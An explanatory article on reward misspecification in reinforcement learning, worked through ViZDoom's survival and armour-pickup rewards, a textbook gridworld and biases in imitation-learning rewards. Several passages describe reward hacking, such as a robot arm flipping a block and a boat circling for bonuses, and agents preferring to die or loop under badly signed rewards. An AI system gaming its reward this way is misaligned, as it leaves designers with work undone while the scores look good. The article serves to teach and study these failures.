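# Reward misspecification in simple 3D games: survival and armour-pickup rewards in ViZDoom

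## How a reward stands in for a goal, and what a ViZDoom designer can set

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and after every step it receives a number calculated by a rule the designer has written, called the reward function. Training changes the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The reward function stands in for the intended goal, which is what the designer actually wants, such as a robot that stacks blocks or a game character that gets to the far end of a corridor alive. Reward misspecification occurs when some behaviour the designer does not want receives a higher total reward than the behaviour the designer does want.

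Reward misspecification also occurs in robots and driving software, but in small games one can often work it out on paper. ViZDoom is a research version of the 1993 shooter *Doom*. A designer can reward the player for staying alive, penalise it for dying, or reward it for reaching a piece of armour, and each of these signals can go wrong in a different way.

### Steps, episodes and returns

ViZDoom's simplest scenario, Basic, illustrates the terms state, action and episode. The agent stands at one wall of a rectangular room, a monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall, and the only buttons are left, right and shoot. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the monster two paces to the left and 50 bullets in the gun. An action is the combination of buttons the agent presses in that state. Each of the three buttons is either pressed or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 actions.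 An episode is one run of the game. In Basic, it ends when the monster dies or after 300 tics. A tic is one step of the Doom engine and lasts 1/35 of a second, so 300 tics last about 8.6 seconds.

According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the reward in Basic is +106 for killing the monster, −5 for every shot and −1 for every tic the agent is alive. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so an agent that kills the monster with its second shot, 30 tics in, has a return of 106 − 10 − 30 = 66. In *ViZDoom*, the paper that introduced the platform, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) gave 101 for the kill and took off 5 only for a miss. Since one hit kills the monster, both rules give the same total for the shots and the kill.

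Most training methods also discount future rewards. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.99, the value Kempka and colleagues used, a kill worth 106 that is 100 steps away counts for about 39 now. A step is one decision, and it may last several tics. The experimenter sets how many tics the game repeats each action for, and the agent receives the sum of the rewards from those tics, as ViZDoom's *DoomGame* explains. If an agent decides every fourth tic, a penalty of 1 per tic becomes a penalty of 4 per step, and the discount applies once every four tics.

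### The reward as a ranking of behaviours

Every run has a return, so a reward function ranks all possible runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent aims for the highest average return. Risky driving that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks below safe driving but above staying parked.

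Many people would rather leave the car parked than crash it on every tenth trip. For a designer who shares that preference, the reward function is misspecified because it ranks an unwanted behaviour above a wanted one, even though the number for each outcome looks sensible. The problem is the exchange rate, meaning how much of one rewarded thing makes up for a given amount of another. Here five safe trips offset one crash, so driving scores higher than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. Doubling all the numbers would not help, because the ranking would stay the same.

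Whether the mistake does any harm depends on what the agent is able to do. If it can learn to drive safely every time, it will, since safe driving still has the highest return. If its best driving crashes one trip in ten, it has to choose between that and parking, and the wrong one has the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely two rankings agree. When there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of behaviours in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four behaviours make six pairs, and the cautious designer disagrees with the reward on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reward with a coefficient this high can still do harm, because the agent may have to choose between the two behaviours it ranks wrongly.

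An agent that earns high reward through such a fault while missing the intended goal is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to the specification, since the learning algorithm worked as intended.

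A sparse reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, usually ranks behaviours correctly, but an untrained agent seldom receives it and so has little to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards they value only for speeding up learning. A careless shaping reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as it did in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the agent went in circles hitting bonus blocks.

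### Why designers write rewards that fail

Experts make these mistakes even on very small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement-learning practitioners to write a reward function for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and on each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The reward depended on only four situations, the combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) departed significantly from what they wanted.

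Booth and colleagues found that the experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, whereas the agent adds the grades up. In an invented example, a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is fed, 0.9 for each step it is hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for each step it is both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the situations correctly, but the agent gets more reward by never eating. If it stands at the water and drinks all day, it averages about 0.7 a step. If it goes back and forth to eat, it averages about 0.6 at most, because it is thirsty on every walk to the water.

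*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) includes the designer's beliefs in its definition of misspecification. The designer has expectations about how often the agent will visit certain states, such as never entering one or reaching another at some point. The designer also has a mental picture of the environment and the agent's abilities, which may be wrong. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if, in that mental picture, every policy the designer thinks the agent might adopt would meet all the expectations. It is misspecified if, in the real environment, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one of them. The designer thought the reward function was fine, but may have held a false belief about what the agent can do, guessed wrongly which policy would earn the most reward, or failed to notice that some policy breaks an expectation.

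Their example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has the switches the wrong way round writes a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that sometimes no reward function will do, because any that works in reality looks wrong to the supervisor. The proof seems to depend on rewarding the agent for pressing a particular switch. If the supervisor could reward reaching the safe state, by whichever switch, the same reward function would work under both the real layout and the one the supervisor believes in. For a game designer, that is a fair argument for rewarding outcomes where possible and leaving the means to the agent.

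This definition is narrower than the ranking one because it covers only the top-ranked policies, and stricter because one bad policy tied for first is enough to make the reward misspecified. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, treat ties as a separate fault, underspecification, and note that it can lead to specification gaming. They also found that people without AI expertise specified rewards about as correctly as goals, so the numerical format is probably not the main obstacle.

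### Telling a wrong reward from other failures

Bad behaviour alone does not show that the reward function is wrong. The reward may be wrong, so that the unwanted behaviour earns more than the intended one. The reward may be right, but the agent never finds it and so never learns what earns it. Or the reward may be right and the agent may collect it throughout training, yet learn a different goal that led to the same behaviour there. Researchers call this last failure goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it can happen even when the designer has specified the goal perfectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent that ignored a coin and went to where the coin used to be.

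A missed reward and a wrong one look different in the training record. If the agent never finds the reward, its return and success rate both stay near zero, whereas with a wrong reward the return rises but the task stays undone. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) counts both patterns in reward functions that two automated systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 robot-hand tasks. Of Eureka's reward functions, 21.2% gave no useful learning signal and 10.4% gave high returns for failure, compared with 12.6% and 4.7% of URDP's. Some of the reward functions that gave no useful signal may also have been wrong, since nobody can tell what an agent would have done if it had learned from them.

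A more direct way to test for a wrong reward is to script the bad behaviour by hand and measure what it earns. Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh did this in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted policies that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place. These earned a comparable amount without any learning, which left the reward function as the only explanation.

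### Maps, scripts and settings in ViZDoom

Kempka and colleagues built ViZDoom so that programs could learn to play from the screen. The agent sees the game in first person, as a grid of coloured pixels (60 by 45 in their first experiment), and acts by pressing buttons. The designer can also give it a few game variables, such as health or ammunition, as numbers. The medkits and fireballs are not labelled, so the agent has to learn what they do from reward.

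A scenario usually consists of two files. The .wad file holds the map and a script that controls events in the game. The script rewards the agent by adding to a particular variable, with a line such as `reward += 100.0;`. ViZDoom's *Creating a custom environment* warns that the decimal point is essential, because the engine treats 100 and 100.0 as different quantities. A designer who types 100 gives the agent almost no reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan exclude such mistakes from their theory.

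The .cfg file sets which buttons work, how long an episode may last and how hard the game is. It also sets a living reward and a death penalty, both zero by default. The living reward is a fixed amount added for every tic the agent is alive, so a positive value rewards survival and a negative value penalises taking time. The death penalty is a fixed amount that the game subtracts when the agent dies. Its sign is easy to get wrong, and a designer who enters a negative number rewards the agent for dying. SLM Lab's *health_gathering.cfg*, a copy of one scenario's settings in a separate software library, has `living_reward = 1` under the comment "Each step is good for you!", then `death_penalty = 100` and a limit of 2,100 tics, which is one minute of play.

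For most of ViZDoom's history, the .cfg file had no reward settings for kills or pickups, so designers had to script those rewards in the map. The scenario documentation still gives this as the rule, but it is out of date. Version 1.3.0, released on 11 February 2026 (ViZDoom, *Release Notes*, 2026), added settings for kills and items, and ViZDoom's *Configuration files* now lists `kill_reward`, `item_reward` and `health_reward`. In older experiments, a reward for a kill or a pickup comes from the map's script or from code the experimenters wrapped around the game.

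Five of the standard scenarios, with the purpose and reward that ViZDoom documents for each, are these:

| Scenario | Stated purpose | Documented reward | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Gathering | Learn to survive without knowing what prolongs life | +1 per tic alive; −100 for death | 2,100 tics |
| Take Cover | Learn that missiles shorten life, and avoid them | +1 per tic alive | None listed |
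| Deadly Corridor | Get to the green armour vest and survive | Plus or minus the change in distance to the vest; −100 for death | 2,100 tics |
| My Way Home | Find the way through a set of rooms to the vest | +1 for reaching the vest; −0.0001 per tic alive | 2,100 tics |
| Deathmatch | Kill as many monsters as possible before death or the time limit | An amount for each kill that depends on the monster | 4,200 tics |

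The vest in My Way Home is a terminal pickup, an item whose collection ends the episode.

### Why small games suit the question

Experiments in games like these run quickly. Kempka and colleagues measured nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames a second on a single processor core, 200 times the speed of normal play. At that rate, the neural network takes up far more of the training time than the game does. The experiments are also repeatable, because the game runs deterministically in the modes where it waits for the agent's decision. ViZDoom can record an episode and play it back with all its rewards, so anyone who doubts a score can watch the episode that produced it.

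The reward function is also public, which is less common than one might expect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) closely reviewed ten papers and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, end conditions and time step. The reviewers had to get details of the other nine through correspondence. The whole reward for Health Gathering fits in one cell of a table, and a reader can work out which behaviour earns the most reward before looking at what any trained agent did.

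## A robot on a small grid: what the reward per step does to the goal

A living reward is usually small compared with the rewards for success and failure. But in a standard example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, changing only the living reward can make the agent go to the goal, go to the failure state or avoid both.

### The grid and its rules

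A robot moves around a grid three squares high and four wide. It starts in the bottom left corner (S). One square is a wall (#), and two are exits that end the episode, one worth +1 and the other −1.

```
 .    .    .   +1
 .    #    .   −1
 S    .    .    .
```

The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips at right angles to it the rest of the time, with a 10% chance for each side. If the wall or the edge of the grid is in the way, it stays where it is. Each step on an ordinary square gives the same reward, r, which the textbook sets at −0.04. The University of Washington's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this a living reward, as ViZDoom does. The example has no discounting (γ = 1).

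Two routes lead from the start to the +1 exit in five moves. One goes up the left side and along the top row. The other goes along the bottom row and up the third column, where a slip to the right puts the robot in the −1 exit.

### Five rewards, five behaviours

In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) keeps the exits and the slipping fixed, varies the reward per step, r, and gives the best policy for five cases. The last two columns of this table come from solving the grid's equations for each policy.

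| Reward per step (r) | Best policy | Average moves from the start | Chance of ending at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Take the nearest exit, even the bad one | 5.0 | 89% |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk | 6.4 | 2.7% |
| −0.04 | Take the safer route to +1 | 6.7 | 1.4% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk | 7.7 | 0% |
| Above 0 | Never leave | No end | 0% |

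Between these ranges, the best policy changes a little at a time. Lecturers still teach the textbook's thresholds, as Mukund (2026) does in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, but two are slightly off. The exact values are −1.6497 rather than −1.6284 and −0.4526 rather than −0.4278.

*Making Complex Decisions*, part of aimacode's online companion to the textbook, includes an exercise on finding every threshold. The hint is that the value of any fixed policy is a straight-line function of r. This value, the average return, is the average reward at the exit plus r times the average number of moves. For the safer route, the average exit reward is 0.973 and the average number of moves is 6.68, so at r = −0.04 the return is 0.973 − 0.267, or about 0.71. A threshold is a point where the lines for two policies cross.

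From the start square, the safer and the shorter policies both go up the left side, since that route is just as short and avoids the −1 exit. They differ in what the robot does if it slips onto the bottom row. From the third square along that row, going straight up past the −1 exit takes 3.8 moves on average and ends at −1 about 13.5% of the time. Going back around takes 8.4 moves on average and ends there 2.6% of the time. The two exits are 2 points apart, so the detour raises the expected exit reward by about 0.22 but takes 4.6 more moves. It is the better of the two policies when the penalty per move is less than about 0.05.

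When each step carries almost no penalty, the best policy makes the robot push against walls near the −1 exit, because it cannot slip into the exit that way. In the square beside the exit, it drives left into the wall until it slips up or down, which takes five attempts on average. In the bottom right corner, directly beneath the exit, it pushes against the bottom edge until it slips left, which takes ten attempts on average.

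At the other extreme, a large enough penalty per move makes the −1 exit the better choice, because it is four moves from the start and the +1 exit is five. If the robot never slipped, the penalty for the extra move would have to exceed 2 points. Because it does slip, a somewhat smaller penalty is enough.

If the designer wants the robot to reach the +1 exit, the rewards in the top and bottom rows of the table are clearly misspecified. The middle three are harder to judge. They all lead the robot to that exit, but they differ in how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk. A designer who sets the reward per step to −0.04 has chosen a particular trade-off between delay and risk, probably without working it out.

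### Why the sign of the living reward matters

Once the robot reaches an exit, it receives nothing more. In Hahsler's *MDP*, a code version of the grid, the reward function returns 0 for any step after an exit. Most episodic tasks work the same way, though usually nobody writes the rule down. The agent therefore compares what it could still earn by continuing with the zero it would earn after exiting.

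A positive living reward gives the robot a reason to avoid ending the episode, because it would lose the rewards from later steps, while a negative one gives it a reason to end the episode and avoid further penalties. Neither effect depends on whether the episode ends in success or death. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the first effect survival bias and the second termination bias.

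Adding a constant to the reward at every step, unlike doubling every reward, can change the ranking of behaviours. This can happen when the agent can influence when the episode ends, because longer runs gain more than shorter ones. If all episodes last 100 steps, adding 1 to each step's reward raises every return by 100 and the ranking stays the same.

The size of the living reward matters as well as its sign. Any r above 0 keeps the robot inside only because this grid has no discounting and no time limit. With discounting, staying forever is worth r/(1 − γ), which is 100r at γ = 0.99, so leaving for +1 is better if r is below 0.01. Similarly, with a time limit, if the robot is next to the +1 exit with 50 steps left, staying is better than leaving only if r is above roughly 0.02.

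If the living reward is negative, the designer has to check that the death penalty is large enough. An agent that faces another n steps, each with a penalty of c, avoids a total penalty of nc by dying at once. Dying is the better choice if nc is greater than the death penalty plus the reward the agent would have received for finishing. In the grid, the difference in reward between the exits corresponds to this sum, and a large enough penalty per step outweighs it.

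Survival bias is harmless when survival is the goal, as with Health Gathering's living reward, but it is a problem when the agent is meant to collect a vest that ends the episode.

### The same bias in learned rewards

A designer can introduce these biases without choosing a living reward. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found them in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward function. A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. For each action it outputs D, the estimated probability that the action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D.

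Researchers commonly turn D into a reward using either −log(1 − D) or log(D). The first is never negative, so it acts as a living reward whatever the discriminator has learned, while the second is never positive and acts as a penalty for every step. In both cases the end of the episode is worth zero.

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal in two moves. A second agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. Half of its four moves are from start to middle, the same proportion as the expert's, so an ideal discriminator gives that move D = 0.5. The move to the goal is half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so its D is 2/3. The expert never moves from the middle back to the start, so D for that move is 0.

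With the always-positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the rewards are 0.301 for start to middle, 0.477 for middle to goal and 0 for going back. At γ = 0.99 the two returns are:

- Expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- Loop: 0.301 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.301 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The loop earns a higher return than the expert's direct route, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert would never make. Going around again delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by 2%, but it also collects the first reward a second time. The expert's route would earn more only if the first reward were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the final one, or about 0.01, and it is thirty times that. With these rewards, the direct route earns more only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than the values people normally use.

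Jena and colleagues reach a similar result for a path of any length. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One move from the end, finishing gives R. Alternating forever between a wrong action and a right one gives 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is at least as good as finishing whenever γ is 0.618 or more.

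The bias can also make a learned reward look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step. They trained the agent without demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. It still scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. On a robot-arm task that required speed, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

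### Giving the ended state a reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, removes the assumption that the agent earns zero reward after an episode ends. It treats the end as a state the agent stays in forever, marked by an extra number in the agent's input. The discriminator is then used to compute a reward for this state, as for any other. If the expert finishes quickly and spends the rest of the time in the ended state, that state earns a high reward, which an agent that loops does not receive.

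In the three-state example, suppose the ended state gives a reward of e per step and the other rewards stay the same. The expert starts receiving e two steps before the looping agent does. The direct route has the higher return when e is above about 0.15, and an ended state with D = 0.5 would give 0.301. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations.

Jena and colleagues object that the method uses the same end state for every episode. A robot that reaches its goal and a robot that falls into lava both enter that state and collect the same reward at every step from then on. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of those rewards is 99 times the reward for a single step, so it can outweigh the difference between a good last move and a bad one.

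They tested this on five small grid tasks. Empty and DoorKey end only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. They propose a "neutral" reward, log(D) − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

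| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The objection predicts that the agent in GoToDoor would open one of the four doors at random, which would score about the 26% reported. The other results are weaker evidence. Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a different learning algorithm, and it also fell short on DoorKey, where there is only one way to finish. Each figure comes from only 60 runs. The problem also seems fixable, since a designer who can detect how an episode ended could give each kind of ending its own state.

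The neutral reward can also fail. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six simulated movement tasks. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral formula had a normalised score of about 0, while the always-positive formula scored above 1. Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a likely cause. Early in training, the discriminator easily detects the agent's clumsy actions, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode by falling over.

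Wang's results for the always-negative formula fit the same explanation. The formula matched the others on only two of the six tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher. Episodes in those two tasks have a fixed length, so the agent cannot avoid the negative rewards by ending an episode early.

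## Health Gathering: paying an agent to stay alive

Survival is the goal in ViZDoom's Health Gathering scenario, so the living reward can be the main reward. The designer still has to decide how much to penalize death and whether to reward the agent for collecting the items that keep it alive.

### The task and its exchange rate

The agent starts in a rectangular room with a green acid floor that damages it at regular intervals. Medikits lie around the room, and more drop in during the episode. Each one restores some health, so the agent has to keep finding them to survive. It can turn left, turn right and move forward. The harder version, Health Gathering Supreme, replaces the open room with a maze and adds vials of poison.

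Both versions give +1 for every tic alive and −100 for death, so a death cancels the reward from 100 tics, which is less than three seconds of play. Surviving the full minute earns 2,100 points, and an agent that dies on the last tic still scores about 2,000. A remake of the task in MiniWorld, a simpler 3D environment from the Farama Foundation, gives +2 per step and −100 for death, so a death cancels the reward from only 50 steps.

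### The 2016 medikit experiment

Kempka and colleagues trained an agent on the maze version using Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. A neural network made the estimates from the screen (120 by 45 colour pixels), the agent's health and the number of the current tic. The network received the last four observations at once, as a simple memory. The agent could move forward and backward and turn left and right, which gave it 16 combinations of buttons, and it skipped ten frames between decisions. The discount factor was 1, so a tic at the end of the minute counted as much as one at the start.

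To help the agent learn, Kempka and colleagues added shaping rewards of 100 for each medikit and −100 for each vial during training, but left them out of the scores they reported. An agent that stands still scores 284. That includes a 100-point penalty for dying, so the agent lives for 384 tics, or about 11 seconds.

After a million training steps, which took 29 hours, the agent's average score was near 1,300. This means it survived for an average of 37 to 40 seconds, depending on how many episodes ended in death. The agent headed for medikits, avoided vials rather clumsily and backed out of dead ends. It also hesitated very often, turning left and right on the spot, and Kempka and colleagues thought this was the most likely direct cause of the disappointing average.

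The agent occasionally reached the perfect score of 2,100 from fairly early in training. Even at the end, though, it seemed that from some starting positions it lived no longer than a player pressing random buttons. The average and best scores dropped suddenly three times during training and then recovered, which Kempka and colleagues could not explain.

The reward function probably did not cause the dithering. An agent that turns on the spot loses health to the acid and collects nothing, so it does badly on both the training reward and the final score. The agent also behaved much better in some episodes, but it had not learned to do so reliably. Medikits in the maze are scarce enough that even human players have to concentrate.

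### A medikit at full health

The shaping rewards are easier to fault. They give 100 points for a medikit regardless of how much good it does the agent.

*TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of the task in which the agent loses 6 health every 8 steps, a medikit restores 20, and a step lasts four tics. A medikit therefore adds about 107 tics of life, which happens to be close to the 100 points that Kempka and colleagues gave for one. But health cannot go above 100, so an agent with 95 health regains only 5, or about 27 tics. At full health a medikit adds nothing, and the agent has used up one it might have needed later.

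Under Kempka and colleagues' training reward, the agent would receive 100 points in all three cases. It would also receive 100 for picking up a medikit in the last second of the episode, when it no longer needs one. If it walked through a vial to reach a medikit, its net shaping reward would be zero, because the vial's penalty would cancel the medikit's reward.

This probably did little harm. The acid keeps draining the agent's health, so it seldom has full health for long, and survival mostly requires collecting medikits. Leaving the shaping rewards out of the score was also a sensible precaution, because an agent could not raise its score by wasting medikits. If the score had included them, collecting 21 medikits would have counted as much as staying alive for the whole minute.

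### Other rewards for the same task

Other researchers have trained agents on versions of this task with quite different rewards. Sobh and Darwish (2018), in *Robust Dual View Deep Agent*, gave +1 for being alive and +5 for each medikit. Amiranashvili and colleagues mainly gave only +1 for each medikit. Hautot, Teuliere and Azzaoui (2022), in *Visual Radial Basis Q-Network*, rewarded the change in the agent's health at each step. Aitchison (2019), in *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments*, also rewarded the change in health, but added 100 for medikits and subtracted 100 for poison.

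| Source | Training reward | Reward for a medikit at full health | Does living longer earn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViZDoom, standard version | +1 per tic, −100 for death | 0 | Yes |
| Kempka and colleagues | The same, plus 100 per medikit and −100 per vial | 100 | Yes |
| Sobh and Darwish | +1 for being alive, +5 per medikit | 5 | Yes |
| Amiranashvili and colleagues | +1 per medikit | 1 | Only through more medikits |
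| Hautot and colleagues | Change in health | 0 | Only with discounting |
| Aitchison | Change in health, plus 100 per medikit and −100 per vial | 100 | Only through more medikits |

Rewarding the change in health solves the problem of the medikit at full health, since the agent's health does not change and it receives nothing. It also penalises poison and acid by the amount of damage they do. The drawback appears when one adds up the rewards over an episode. If h₀ is the agent's health at the start, h₁ its health after one step and so on, the undiscounted return is

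(h₁ − h₀) + (h₂ − h₁) + … + (h_T − h_{T−1}) = h_T − h₀

The health gains and losses during an episode cancel out, leaving only the difference between final and starting health. An agent that starts with 100 health and dies has a return of −100, whether it dies after 11 seconds or after 59. An agent that reaches the time limit gets its final health minus 100. It therefore has a reason to survive to the end, but gains nothing by lasting longer if it can't get that far.

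Aitchison used a discount factor of 1, so this applies to the health part of his reward. Over a whole episode, that part could range only from −100 to 0, a difference equal to the reward for one medikit. His agent's incentive to live longer came almost entirely from the medikits it could collect in the extra time.

Discounting changes the result, because a loss of health then counts for less the later it comes. If health counts as 0 after death, the return is

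−h₀ + (1 − γ)(h₁ + γh₂ + γ²h₃ + …)

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. Apart from the starting health, which the agent cannot change, the return is therefore a weighted average of its future health. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent keeps its health at 50 until it dies. The average is 19.7 if it dies after 50 steps, 43.3 after 200 and 49.1 after 400. Living longer now gives a higher return, although the second 200 steps add only about 6 points.

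An agent that dies early can still have a higher weighted average health than one that survives. An agent that spends 50 steps at full health and then dies has an average of 39.5, while one that lives forever at 30 health has an average of 30. This ranking is wrong for a designer who wants survival. It may rarely matter in this game, because the agent needs medikits both to keep its health up and to stay alive.

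The same issue affects how researchers score their agents. Aitchison reported average health over the episode, counting time spent dead as 0, to distinguish an agent that stays healthy from one that barely survives. An idle agent scored 11.6 on this measure, and a perfect one would score close to 100. An agent that survived the whole minute at 10 health would therefore score lower than the idle agent, which died.

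Aitchison's agents did not have that conflict. He tried eight settings for how often the network updated, and average health and the standard score fell together, from 42 and 1,163 at the best setting to 18 and 538 at the worst. At one setting, his best run had a standard score of 1,374, slightly above Kempka and colleagues' average.

Hautot and colleagues used the change in health as the reward but scored agents by how long they survived, up to 2,100 steps. In an open room without poison, their method averaged 1,809 steps from greyscale images. A standard deep Q-network averaged 1,519, and a third method, which first compressed the images, averaged 601. The last two could get stuck against walls. All three received the same reward, so the differences came from how they learned.

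### Take Cover and the redundant death penalty

Take Cover also gives +1 for every tic alive, but it has no death penalty. Monsters along the far wall throw fireballs at the agent, which can only move left and right to avoid them. More monsters appear as time passes, and the episode ends when the agent dies.

It may seem that the designer should also penalise death, as in Health Gathering. In fact, a penalty would not change which policy is best. Suppose the agent makes a decision every tic and dies after T steps. Its living rewards add up to 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1), which equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). A death penalty of P arrives with the last of these rewards, so it subtracts γ^(T−1)P. Averaged over many episodes, the return is

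1/(1 − γ) − E[γ^T] × (1/(1 − γ) + P/γ)

where E[γ^T] is the average of γ^T. The first term is what an agent would earn by living forever. The agent can affect only E[γ^T], which gets smaller the longer it survives. The bracket it is multiplied by is positive for any penalty, so the best policy is always the one with the smallest E[γ^T].

With γ = 0.99 and no penalty for dying, an agent that dies after 50 steps has a return of 39.5, and one that dies after 200 has a return of 86.6. With a penalty of 100, the returns are −21.6 and 73.1. The penalty roughly doubles the gap, but the agent that survives longer has the higher return in both cases.

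The formula also shows that if the designer gets the sign wrong and rewards death, the best policy at γ = 0.99 stays the same as long as that reward is below 99. With a reward of 100, dying at once is best, because the agent would earn 1 for the step and 100 for the death, compared with a total of 100 for living forever.

The discount factor, unlike the penalty, affects which policy is best. For example, one policy might always die after 100 steps, while another dies after either 10 or 300 with equal probability. The second lives longer on average, at 155 steps. But at γ = 0.99 its average γ^T is 0.48, compared with 0.37 for the first, so the agent should prefer the first. With no discounting, it should prefer the second.

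A time limit makes the death penalty matter again, because some episodes can now end without a death. In Health Gathering with no discounting, the expected return is the average number of tics alive minus 100 times the probability of dying before the limit. Suppose one policy reaches the 2,100-tic limit half the time and otherwise dies at tic 1,000, while another always dies at tic 1,580. The first survives 1,550 tics on average, so without a penalty the second is better. With a penalty of 100, the returns are 1,500 and 1,480, and the first is better.

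The penalty can change which of two policies scores higher only if their average survival times differ by less than 100 tics. A designer who cares mainly about whether the agent survives to the end of the episode would need a much larger penalty, while one who wants the agent to live as long as possible could leave it out.

### Why a correct reward can teach slowly

Few of these researchers trained their agents on the living reward and death penalty alone. In the documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel, the developers report that these two rewards had a negative effect on training in preliminary tests. By default, EnvPool rewards changes in game variables such as health and armour instead.

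They give no figures, and there are at least two possible explanations. The reward could be wrong for some of the combat scenarios that EnvPool also runs, where a living reward may encourage the agent to hide. In Health Gathering, the reward suits the goal but gives the agent very little information about which actions help.

The agent receives +1 for each tic it survives, whether it is walking towards a medikit or facing a wall. If it picks up a medikit at 75 health, its rewards do not change until it would otherwise have died. At the rate an idle agent loses health, that is about 290 tics, or eight seconds, later. By then the agent has made dozens of other decisions, any of which might be the reason it is still alive.

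Amiranashvili and colleagues measured how much delays like this matter. They rewarded the agent for each medikit but postponed both the reward and the gain in health. A delay of two steps, roughly a fifth of a second, lowered the performance of their better methods by 8–12%. A delay of eight steps, about one second, lowered it by 30–70%. With a delay of 32 steps, no method they tried did better than a trivial score.

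The ordinary living reward is a little easier to learn from than this suggests, because the agent observes its health rise as soon as it takes a medikit. The network must first learn from many episodes ending in death that higher health leads to a longer life. After that, it can estimate the medikit's value immediately.

An immediate reward can also be hard to learn from. Amiranashvili and colleagues compared a reward of +1 per medikit with one proportional to the change in health. The health-based reward arguably describes the goal better, but it is noisier because the acid reduces health only on every eighth step and the reward for a medikit depends on how close the agent is to full health.

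The effect depended on the learning method. Temporal-difference methods, which include Q-learning, use the rewards from the next few steps plus the network's estimate of all later rewards. They did significantly worse with the noisier reward, especially when they used only five steps. A method that added up the actual rewards over a fixed number of steps performed within 1% of the same level with either reward.

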